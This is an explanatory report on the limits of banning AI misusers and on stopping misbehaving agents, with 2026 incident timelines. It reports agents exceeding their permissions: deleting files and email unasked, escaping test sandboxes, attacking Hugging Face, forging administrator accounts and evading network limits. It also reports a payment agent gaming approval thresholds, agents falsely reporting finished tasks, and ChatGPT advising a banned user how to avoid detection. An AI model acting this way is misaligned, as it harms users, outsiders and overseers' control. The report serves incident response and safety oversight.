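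A banned group can also switch to a competitor. Anthropic linked the radio propagandist to Politology, a Russian influence organisation that grew out of the Wagner network. OpenAI found signs that Dark Clark was connected to the same organisation, but did not firmly attribute it. If both links are real, Politology had access to two of the leading American models, and a ban by one company would have left it with access to the other's model. Someone banned by every provider can still download an open-weight model, which needs no account.

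A ban can still slow an operator down, since each new account requires a new phone number, payment card and VPN, and the operator may make a mistake in getting them that helps investigators. Strict limits on who can use a model seem to work better than bans after the fact. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

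Anthropic believes it stopped several influence operations before they found an audience. LKM's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and attracted little visible engagement. But propaganda of this kind often fails on its own, so the small audience doesn't prove that the ban worked. A fair test would compare an operation's output before and after a ban, which AI companies can't easily do because they can no longer observe the operators after they leave.

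Bans are even weaker against distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms prohibit using it to build competing models. Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

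A propagandist who loses an account has to find another before producing the next article. But a company distilling a model keeps the answers it has already collected, so a ban only limits how much more it can collect, and an account is worth opening even if it lasts only a few days. To prevent the copying, the developer would have to recognise it within the first few requests, when it may look like heavy use by an ordinary customer.

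### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company decided not to alert them and banned the account. On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself.

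The ban had barely interrupted her use of ChatGPT. She soon opened a second account and told the chatbot about the ban, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026), which draws on her chat history and three unnamed sources. ChatGPT explained why OpenAI had flagged her and how to avoid being flagged again. She went on discussing weapons and past massacres for eight months, until the day of the attack. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her. In a letter to the Canadian government reported by The Canadian Press (2026), the company acknowledged that it had found the second account only after the police named her, and promised to improve its detection.

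OpenAI said it did not call the police when it banned the first account because it had not seen "credible and imminent planning". But a ban makes it hard to observe whether an attack is imminent. In June 2025, the attack was still eight months away. A company that bans a user that early and misses their next account won't see the plan become concrete. It should either refer cases to the police earlier or be confident that it can recognise the person when they return.

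Victims and their families have since filed more than three dozen lawsuits. Complaints filed in September allege that the company's public relations officials overruled a recommendation by its safety investigators to alert the police. In NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that politics or public relations played any part, and says that the global affairs chief named in the complaints was not involved in the original decision. No court has resolved the dispute.

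In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". He had already asked for a national rule on when AI companies must report a user, to replace each company's own threshold. Nobody can know whether a police visit in 2025 would have prevented the attack, but it was the only measure under discussion that could have reached the attacker outside ChatGPT.

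### Privacy and wrongful bans

Reporting more users would mean more police visits to people who were never going to hurt anyone. OpenAI gave this as a reason for its high reporting threshold. According to SeekYourSounds' *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned*, the company tries to avoid over-enforcement because it can be distressing, for example when officers turn up at a user's home. Investigations can also be intrusive before anyone is reported, because people tell chatbots things that they would not post in public, and an investigator has to read some of them to find out whether a threat is real.

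OpenAI has responded by adding steps between doing nothing and calling the police, while continuing to stress privacy. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user appears fixated on violence or intent on seriously harming someone. The French article *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* explains that OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account if this happens several times. A suspension does less damage than a permanent ban if the system has mistaken a novelist's writing for a real threat. It also leaves a dangerous user with an account that OpenAI already knows, which may be safer than driving that person to open a new one.

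Users who lose an account by mistake mainly complain that nobody explains why. No AI Lockout, a campaign against wrongful bans, argues that ordinary users have only "a form and silence", while a public post can sometimes get a platform to look again. It wants every appeal to get a real review and an explanation of the decision. The campaign cites the 3.3% success rate of appeals to Anthropic in late 2025 as a sign of the scale of the problem, but a low rate alone doesn't show whether the bans were accurate or the reviews were careless.

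In reply, Anthropic mostly points to its procedure, under which its safeguards team can investigate further after an appeal and banned individuals can still retrieve their data. This protects someone's old conversations but does little for a person who needs the model for work right away. Giving a reason for each ban would help honest users correct mistakes, but it would also help misusers learn what triggers the detectors. A company could reduce that risk by naming the rule the user broke but not the message that triggered the alert. For minor or doubtful violations, it could also suspend the account and hear the appeal before making the ban permanent.

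### When there are too many misusers to ban

Sometimes misuse is so common, or so easy, that banning individual users can't keep up. In early January 2026, large numbers of people on the social network X were asking its chatbot Grok to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them undressed or in revealing clothes. Anyone could make the request by replying to a post. X could ban the people who did so, but other users would still have been able to use the function.

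X first limited Grok's image generation and editing on the network to paying subscribers. This restricted potential abusers to people whose payment details the company held, which makes a ban harder to evade. But anyone willing to pay could continue, and the British government complained that X had turned the abuse into a premium service. Within days, X announced that it would block all users, including subscribers, from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing. A swimwear shop with a consenting model lost the function too, but that is a small loss when the alternative is to judge consent from a photograph, which neither software nor a human reviewer can do reliably.

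OpenAI has made a similar choice about information on violence. ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct past mass attacks in detail, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. For teenagers, it will also withhold practical information about weapons, even when there is no sign of violent intent. Historians and worried parents will sometimes get a worse answer, but OpenAI no longer has to guess which users asking these questions are dangerous.

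The broadest restriction of this kind is to withhold a model altogether. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause spares Anthropic from having to find people who are already misusing a more capable model. It does not affect the models already on sale, which are the ones people have been misusing. Apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more powerful Fable and Mythos classes. Anthropic credits the safeguards on Fable and Mythos with making them much less useful for hacking. If it is right, applying equally strong filters to the older models would reduce present misuse more than delaying the next model.

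## Stopping an agent or model that acts on its own

When a model causes harm by itself, the operator has to stop the software, which can be hard even with one agent on a home computer. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of safety research at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw work on her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of messages without asking. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on, according to Fortune (2026).

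A message telling an agent to stop works only if the model reads it and complies, so a reliable procedure uses only controls that work without the model's cooperation. Two such controls are ending the program on the computer and cancelling the agent's access at the email provider. Yue could perhaps have cancelled that access from her phone.

### The steps, from one session to every copy

The operator starts with the narrowest measure and moves to wider ones if the harm continues. A business with one faulty agent will rarely need to do more than block the agent's network access. The wider measures are mostly for a developer whose model is at fault.

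Staff begin by suspending the agent's session, which freezes the program. The agent takes no further steps, and investigators can still copy its working memory, which killing the program would erase. Suspension doesn't recall a command the agent has already sent, such as a bank transfer, and it may not stop helper agents running elsewhere. AI Investigations, which publishes an unofficial playbook for small teams, also advises against asking the agent to explain itself at this stage, because the answer would contaminate the record.

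Staff then withdraw the agent's credentials and tools. In the playbook, cancelling credentials comes before suspending the agent. That order is better if staff can't tell where the agent is running or suspect that it has copied its keys. If they can suspend the agent with one click, they should do that first, since cancelling a dozen credentials takes longer. Staff should cancel each credential at the service that accepts it, because deleting it from the agent's computer leaves any copies valid.

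An agent can keep its access even after staff cancel its credentials. Reco, a security company, points out that an incomplete cancellation can miss open sessions and refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new short-lived keys. Some systems check an agent's permission only at start-up and keep relying on the result, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber-security agencies from four other countries. Staff should therefore try an old credential to confirm that it fails. They should also disable the agent's accounts rather than delete them, since deletion can erase the activity history.

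Removing the tools matters because an agent may find new credentials, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish an agent's permissions from its affordances, meaning the resources through which it could affect the world. Cancelling a password removes a permission but leaves the connection to the payment system in place, so an agent that finds another password could use it again.

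Blocking network access stops uploads and cuts off instructions from outside, but a program can still delete files on its own machine. The block also has to cover indirect routes. OpenAI's test machines had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents reached it through Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software packages. During the clean-up, OpenAI first blocked all outgoing traffic from programs in that research environment, and later removed Artifactory from it. Cutting the network closes the agent's open connections and may stop the machine from sending its logs to a central store, so staff should record the connections first if the harm allows time for it.

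If several agents are working together, staff have to end the whole run, starting with the program that launches and coordinates them, because that program may otherwise replace each agent they stop. Ending the run doesn't stop other runs of the same model, and it erases the agents' working memory and temporary files. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, calls for making forensic copies before containment, which is sound advice once the agent is frozen. In July, OpenAI ended the active runs of ExploitGym, the security test involved, and then blocked the test from launching so that nobody could restart it by mistake.

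If the fault is in the model itself, the developer must stop serving that version. Every agent that relies on the developer's servers then loses access to it at once. But scripts that the agents have already started keep running because they don't need the model, and a business's software may automatically switch to another model and continue the task. Replacing the faulty version with an earlier one has the same limits. The developer should keep one copy of the faulty version in a sealed environment, because investigators can't replay the incident without it.

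Locking the weights prevents anyone inside the company from starting new instances. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints (versions of a model's weights saved at different points in training) to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations, and began changing the encryption keys. Locking the weights doesn't stop instances that are already running, because they have their own copies in memory, so the developer has to shut those down as well. Deleting the weights would be more final but would destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

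The last step is to search for related checkpoints, since a fault learned in training can be present in every version from the same run. OpenAI also stopped training and running models derived from the one at fault. Days after reporting that it had shut down the whole family, it found another checkpoint still running with little traffic. Staff should check what the machines are actually running as well as the official list of models, because a researcher may have saved a copy under another name. The search destroys no evidence if staff suspend routine deletion of old checkpoints, but it can't find copies outside the company's systems.

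### What a stopped agent leaves behind

Ending an agent's process may not end the incident, because the agent may have set up things that keep running without it. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents that ran around the clock. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, and it can also start tasks at set times in separate sessions. If staff end the current session but leave the schedule in place, the agent can restart within half an hour. In the study, the agents rarely used the timers unprompted and the timers often failed, but a more reliable scheduler would remove the protection those failures gave.

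OpenClaw agents also keep long-term memories in files and can rewrite the files that hold their operating instructions. A new session reads those files and may pick up the same bad plan. Staff should copy the files for the investigators, then restore the versions from before the incident.

An agent's programs are harder to stop when they run on other people's machines. On 11 July, one of OpenAI's agents installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked a dataset on the site for new commands every five seconds. Stopping the agent at OpenAI would have left the script running, and any other agent that could write to the dataset could have sent it commands. Another agent took a trusted software image, a ready-made package from which test machines start up, and replaced it with one it controlled. OpenAI found no sign that any machine loaded the replacement, but one that did would have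 run the agent's code automatically, so restarting the test machines could have made the incident worse.

On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found stolen key material and code for forging logins, which earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that needed no password to read. They used them to make themselves administrators. Shutting down the first model would not have prevented this. Cancelling the forged logins would not have prevented it either, because the agents could have forged more until staff replaced the key. Stix and colleagues grade losses of control by severity and by persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt. Keys and code left behind can make a fairly small incident persistent.

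To clean up, staff need a list of everything the agent changed. They should compile it from the logs of the services the agent used, because the agent's own account is unreliable. Shapira and colleagues saw several agents report finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its whole email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. According to Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), stopping an agent takes minutes, but establishing what it did takes longer and depends on preparation before the incident.

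### A payment agent that has to be stopped

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to pay suppliers, answer their emails and update their records. Payments above $10,000 need a manager's approval. The agent is told to clear all overdue invoices by the end of the month, so it splits the large ones into payments of $9,500 that don't need approval, and it pays some of them twice. Security agencies call this specification gaming, which means achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. On Friday afternoon, a supplier phones to ask about a duplicate payment.

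The finance manager suspends the agent and has its bank login cancelled. By then the agent has sent four mistaken payments worth $38,000 and scheduled 60 more, worth $570,000, for Monday. Cancelling the login does not cancel the scheduled payments, because the bank already has the orders. The manager should call the bank to stop them before anyone tries to recover the $38,000.

| What the agent did | Can the business undo it? | Remedy |
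|---|---|---|
| Scheduled 60 payments for Monday | Yes, until the bank sends them | Cancel them with the bank |
| Changed suppliers' details in the company's records | Yes, if the system keeps earlier versions | Restore the old details and confirm them with the suppliers |
| Created a second login to the accounts system | Yes, but not everything it did with the login | Disable the login and review its activity |
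| Sent four duplicate payments | Usually only if the suppliers cooperate | Ask for refunds or deduct the money from later invoices |
| Emailed one supplier's prices to a competitor | No | Tell the supplier and offer compensation |
| Cancelled an order for goods that have since sold out | No | Buy elsewhere, probably at a higher price |

An agent may disadvantage someone who has no connection to its user. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an Australian case in which an AI assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The gym could put that customer back on the list before the class, but afterwards it could only offer something else.

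### What users, businesses and developers can stop

A user can stop a single task, but often not in time. In September 2026, a developer told Anthropic's Claude Code to repair some software using copies of his files. Some of the copied folders were pointers to the originals, and the agent followed them while cleaning up. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, it deleted 48,218 live files in less than two minutes, along with the local history he could have used to restore them.

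William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, asked Claude to update some page numbers. While he was at lunch, it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He got the files back from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. A stop button would have been little use to either man, and Baude was better off only because his backup survived the deletion.

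A business can disconnect all its agents at once by cancelling their credentials or disabling the software connection they use, but this also cuts off every employee who relies on that connection. The same model could still make the same mistake at another business, so the business should report the fault to the developer, who may otherwise never learn that the model needs fixing. Under the Coalition for Secure AI's division of duties, businesses are responsible for detecting incidents in their own applications and developers for making the underlying model robust.

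A business attacked by someone else's agents can defend only its own systems. According to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion before OpenAI had found evidence of the escape, but OpenAI's tests continued.

A developer can stop every copy of the model that it hosts, but it has no control over its customers' other systems. It can't cancel the wholesaler's bank login or delete an account that an agent created on a customer's server. Even after the developer shuts the model down completely, each affected business still has to do its own clean-up.

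### Why an attempt to stop a model can fail

An attempt to stop an agent can fail if it depends on a system the agent can affect. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over a cluster of machines managed by Kubernetes, software that starts and stops programs. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not describe the agents using this access to avoid being stopped, but an agent with such rights could start new programs as fast as staff ended the old ones. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests. The controls for stopping an agent therefore need to be on separate machines, with separate logins, that the agent can't reach. If an agent may have tampered with the controls, staff should rebuild the system from a clean copy, as OpenAI did with its compromised cluster.

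Staff may also not know every place the model is running. Agents can start helper agents and pass tasks along chains that their operators don't always see. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a register of approved agents, comparing it regularly with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent that isn't on it. Refusing access this way helps in an emergency because staff can block unknown copies without finding them first. It won't stop an agent that has stolen the login of a registered one, and it will block some harmless agents that nobody remembered to register.

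Finally, the person who receives the alert may lack the authority to act on it. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June had worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand how significant the messages were. OpenAI has not said whether the on-call staff could have stopped the test themselves. The company is now specifying who may pause an activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

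In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample plan, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer carries it out, and they consult the lawyers. That process is reasonable for a product with millions of users but too slow for a single agent that misbehaves overnight. In that case, whoever is on duty should be able to pause the agent and explain the decision afterwards.

### Checks before restarting

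An operator shouldn't restart an agent until staff can explain why it misbehaved. Staff should reproduce the fault in a sealed environment with the old setup, then repeat the test with the fix in place. The number of repeats they need depends on how often the fault appeared. If the agent misbehaved in 20% of replays before the fix, a useless fix would still produce 20 clean replays in a row about 1% of the time. If it misbehaved in only 1% of replays, a useless fix would pass the same test 82% of the time, and staff would need about 300 clean replays to reduce that chance to 5%.

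Closing the route an agent used is not enough if the cause remains. Before resuming its tests on 7 July, OpenAI removed the shared login that the agents had exploited and blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory, but the agents soon found a different flaw. OpenAI later established that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed in messages to one another. A better fix would also have removed the tasks that appeared impossible, because they prompted much of the agents' search for a way out.

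Staff then check that nothing harmful remains. They replace every credential the agent could have read, even if the agent never used it, and go through the list of accounts, scheduled jobs and files. They should restore the agent's memory and instructions from a backup made before the first sign of trouble, which may have come long before the first alert. OpenAI's agents, for example, had been leaving notes for each other since May.

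The agent should return with fewer permissions and closer monitoring, and should do only a small part of its work at first. OpenAI decides separately for each type of work whether the affected models may resume, and it did not automatically clear even its lower-risk hacking tests. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends getting leaders' approval at key stages of the recovery. The person under the most pressure to get the agent working again should not approve the restart. Before the agent gets its full workload back, staff should stop it once as a test and confirm that its credentials fail, its scheduled jobs do not run and its helper agents have stopped.

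## How long real halts took: the incidents of July to September 2026

Three incidents in 2026 have published timings precise enough to show how quickly staff can stop misbehaving agents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Later that month, agents in an AISI test attacked people and projects outside it. In September, an OpenAI agent found a way out of a closed training environment. AISI ended its test within about an hour of the alert. OpenAI staff began shutting down the July test for good 22 days after the first security alert about it.

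All three incidents happened during testing or training, where a stop mainly inconveniences researchers. Only a few OpenAI staff used the research model that did most of the damage in July. A company halting a public product would also have to consider its customers, and would probably hesitate longer. But it might notice the problem sooner if its safeguards were running. OpenAI had switched off the ones it uses in its products, including a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI later tested this second model on a sample of runs from the July attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

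Most of the timings come from OpenAI. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, worked on OpenAI's premises to investigate the July attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside their remit. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't confirm how fast OpenAI reacted.

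These are also the incidents that somebody caught in time to stop something. OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). In one, agents entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell the agency that runs it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. Including such cases would make the average much worse.

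### Alerts that did not end the test

Staff at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to, according to OpenAI. On 26 June, agents in the ExploitGym security test gained administrator rights over the Artifactory server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The on-call staff traced it to the test and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

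They correctly understood that the activity came from a test but drew the wrong conclusion. They seem to have been reassured that there was no outside attacker. A halt on 27 June would have come two weeks before the breach at Hugging Face, but the agents kept using their new rights until 4 July.

The agents might have gone on for longer if they had not broken the Artifactory server. They sent it so much traffic that it stopped working late on 4 July, and the staff repairing it found an unauthorised account. The staff opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July (July times are in UTC), took the server offline and had a rebuilt one running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours later.

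Staff blocked the route the agents had used, cancelled the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. That would have been a quick and competent response to an ordinary break-in, where the intruder is outside the company and work can resume once the hole is closed. But these intruders were OpenAI's own agents, so resuming work meant starting them again. The repair may have looked sound, because three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July agents were back on the internet, and by 16:01 they had a new message board.

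### The attack on Hugging Face

According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the restarted test, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Agents got their first secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, and ran their first command on one of those servers at 16:07. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on a single server to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. By the end of 13 July, they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

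OpenAI did not stop any of this. Its first public statement, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, credits Hugging Face's security team with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's own systems. The attack also shrank early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents in two separate batches cut off at the same point. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but OpenAI cannot have ended them because of the attack, since it did not yet know that its agents were attacking anyone.

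Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved.

OpenAI believes that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Under the company's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, staff would then have had plenty of time to pause the test. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying the incident and knew what to look for. It also assumes that people would stop the test once paged, but on 27 June the people who received an alert investigated it and let the test continue.

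### From the July alert to the last checkpoint

The alert that finally ended the test came on 19 July. It concerned unusual use of accounts connected with Artifactory, and at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face. The technical report by OpenAI gives these times for the hours that followed:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets |
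| 15:59 | Agents take control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | Agents solve one of the test's challenges |
| 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the test runs |
| 00:55 the next day | Staff delete the administrator account |

Staff began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. If they had ended every run within an hour, as AISI did nine days later, the agents could not have taken any of the actions in the table. The delay is easier to understand than the one in June, because the alert pointed to misused accounts and staff first had to work out who was using them. But while they investigated, they could have paused the tests with access to Artifactory, one of which had caused the previous two alerts.

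The clean-up continued into the first hours of 20 July, when staff terminated six pods (groups of programs running on a cluster) that the models had created. They also disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used to exchange messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. The account from 16:48 lasted just over eight hours, and staff were already stopping the agents for most of that time. A team can work through lists this long in a night, but it has to finish them, because a single administrator account left working could let another agent back in.

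Something similar had already happened on 19 July, when agents running a different model used key material stolen six days earlier to make themselves administrators. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that this model came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing for release. A stop list limited to the models behind the Hugging Face attack would not have included the model used on 19 July.

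On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from starting. Stopping the research model behind most of the intrusion took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work on the model's family and had locked the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down a little-used checkpoint it had missed.

The ten days between the alert and the last checkpoint are a better measure of how long it takes to stop a model than the five and a half hours on 19 July. Staff can stop a test by blocking everything that runs under its name, but a model in development exists as many saved versions across several projects, and staff can be sure they have stopped it only if somebody knows where all the versions are. Searching for heavy use of computing power would find the most active copies first and could easily miss one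 that uses little.

### The kill switch that failed on 20 September

OpenAI announced its expanded monitoring on 18 August. A month later, the monitoring detected an agent that had escaped, but the mechanism for stopping it failed.

The agent was in a training run and had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues, without access to the live internet. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent first tried a test question and was told that the capital of France is Paris. It then sent 18 more questions, of which 14 contained clues from the task and four asked about ways to reach more of the internet. The agent never identified the blogger.

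DonanımHaber, a Turkish technology site, gives the times from OpenAI's report. The agent got its answer at 09:50. The monitoring system raised a highest-priority alert at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it at 10:05. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically through what the press has called a kill switch, a mechanism prepared in advance to stop a model quickly, but the run continued until staff stopped it manually at 12:34.

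Other accounts are consistent with these times. Tom's Hardware reports that the alert came within 15 minutes of the breach and was acknowledged three minutes later. Business Standard puts the manual stop about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the same figure. All of these accounts rely on OpenAI's report, so they don't independently confirm it.

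The run lasted 164 minutes after the agent got its answer. The alert took 12 of those minutes and the acknowledgement another three. The remaining 149 minutes, or 91% of the total, passed after a person knew about the problem. Changing one step at a time shows which improvement would have helped most:

| Change | Minutes from the chatbot's answer to the stop |
|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 164 |
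| The alert comes instantly | 152 |
| Staff pause the run 30 minutes after the alert | 42 |
| A person ends the run on acknowledging the alert | 15 |
| The kill switch works as soon as the alert comes | 12 |

A perfect alarm would have saved 12 minutes, while a working kill switch would have saved 152. After an incident like this, money is better spent on stopping agents than on detecting misbehavior a little faster. Some remedies cost almost nothing. If the person who acknowledged the alert had been allowed to end the run and had done so, the agent would have been offline by 10:05, even with the kill switch broken.

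The broken switch also seems to have slowed people down. OpenAI found that the run's failure to stop automatically caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped at all. Staff may have assumed that the run was still going because the system had classified it as harmless. To avoid this, an operator could make every top-priority alert start a countdown that stops the run unless a person cancels it, and page staff again if the run is still going when the countdown ends. OpenAI's planned automatic shutdown for unanswered alerts would not have been enough in September, because somebody responded within three minutes.

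In July, 98% of the delay came before the alert. Agents got back on the internet on 8 July, the alert came about 276 hours later, on 19 July, and staff began stopping the agents less than six hours after that. OpenAI was therefore right to spend heavily on monitoring after July. The spending probably helped to cut detection time from eleven days to twelve minutes, which left the stop itself as the slowest step.

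Detection still had gaps in September. OpenAI had a sensor for the kind of unusual traffic the agent used, but it did not cover that training environment. When the company searched its records, it found that other agents had tried similar routes. Some had received only a standard notice that the outside service had closed, and in some cases the monitoring system had treated the notice as proof that the agent had no internet access. An agent's failed attempt to find a way out still deserves attention, because the next attempt may work. The 12-minute detection time is for a successful attempt that OpenAI noticed and does not account for attempts it missed.

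Stopping the agent took 149 minutes, but the delay did little damage this time because the agent only questioned a chatbot. In July, agents spread from one Hugging Face server to several clusters in less than 13 hours, about five times as long as this stop took.

### Why AISI stopped its test faster

| Alert | Response | Time from alert to stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 27 June | Staff let the test continue | No stop |
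| OpenAI, 5 July | Staff took the server offline and resumed tests on 7 July | Same day |
| OpenAI, 19 July | Staff began ending the test runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| AISI, 28 July | Staff ended every run and isolated the machines | About an hour |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Staff ended the run by hand | 2 hours 32 minutes |

AISI's staff stopped everything on 28 July before they understood what was happening, whereas OpenAI's staff had investigated first on 19 July. AISI may also have had a clearer warning. Data leaving a test machine through Tor is hard to explain innocently, but a badly written script can cause odd requests from an internal account.

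Scale probably mattered too. The published comparison of the two models in AISI's test covers 78 runs, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on machines shared with other research projects. AISI could end its whole test without interrupting anyone else's work. An hour is therefore a reasonable target for one team's small test, but may be too ambitious for a developer that has to find every affected run across a large company. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations across the company by agent type or test type, which should reduce that difference.

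AISI's hour starts at the alert, but its agents had already acted against outsiders by then. OpenAI reports that one of the models in the test, its GPT-5.6 Sol, reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. One model had also found and used what another left behind at OpenAI nine days earlier, but this time the models came from different companies. Neither developer could have prevented this by stopping only its own model, because the token would have stayed public.

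### The two pauses and how they ended

Ending a test stops the agents that are running. OpenAI also decided twice in 2026 to pause much wider areas of its research until it trusted its defences again.

The July pause began immediately after OpenAI discovered the intrusion. The company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited way to execute code "fairly quickly" and then decided on the remaining projects one by one. OpenAI had earlier taken a similar approach on a smaller scale, when it withdrew a long-running internal model and allowed it back only for limited use.

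Separately, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, starting in late July according to Kahn. The research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release, so the pause mostly affected models that had not taken part. OpenAI still had good reason to pause, because a closed environment that had failed to contain one capable model could not be trusted to contain another.

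The public learned about the pause on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that work on customer products continued during the pause. Many projects involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure environments, with priority given to safety and alignment research. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold and had not started by 26 August. The company set no start date. It first wanted to train and test on a smaller scale and gather more evidence that its models were behaving as intended.

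The next escape came 33 days after the August announcement. Kahn concludes that the new security measures were insufficient, which is plainly true of the barrier between the agent and the internet. OpenAI wrote that its safety case, the argument for why the training was safe enough to run, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring did detect the escape. But neither assumption covers what happens after detection, which is another weakness because a detected agent can keep going until somebody stops it.

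After stopping the September run, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI safety lead, described a broader pause on X, writing that all inference for these models had stopped, which would include running them without tools. The official wording is probably more accurate. OpenAI said it would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, which means attacking its own defences to find weaknesses. A spokesperson told Axios that the company would also want "alignment improvements" in place.

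Work resumed on 1 October. OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment* and put the length of the pause at 11 days, counted from the day of the escape. OpenAI decided on the wider pause sometime between the escape and its announcement of the pause on 25 September, so most of the affected projects may have stopped for as little as six days.

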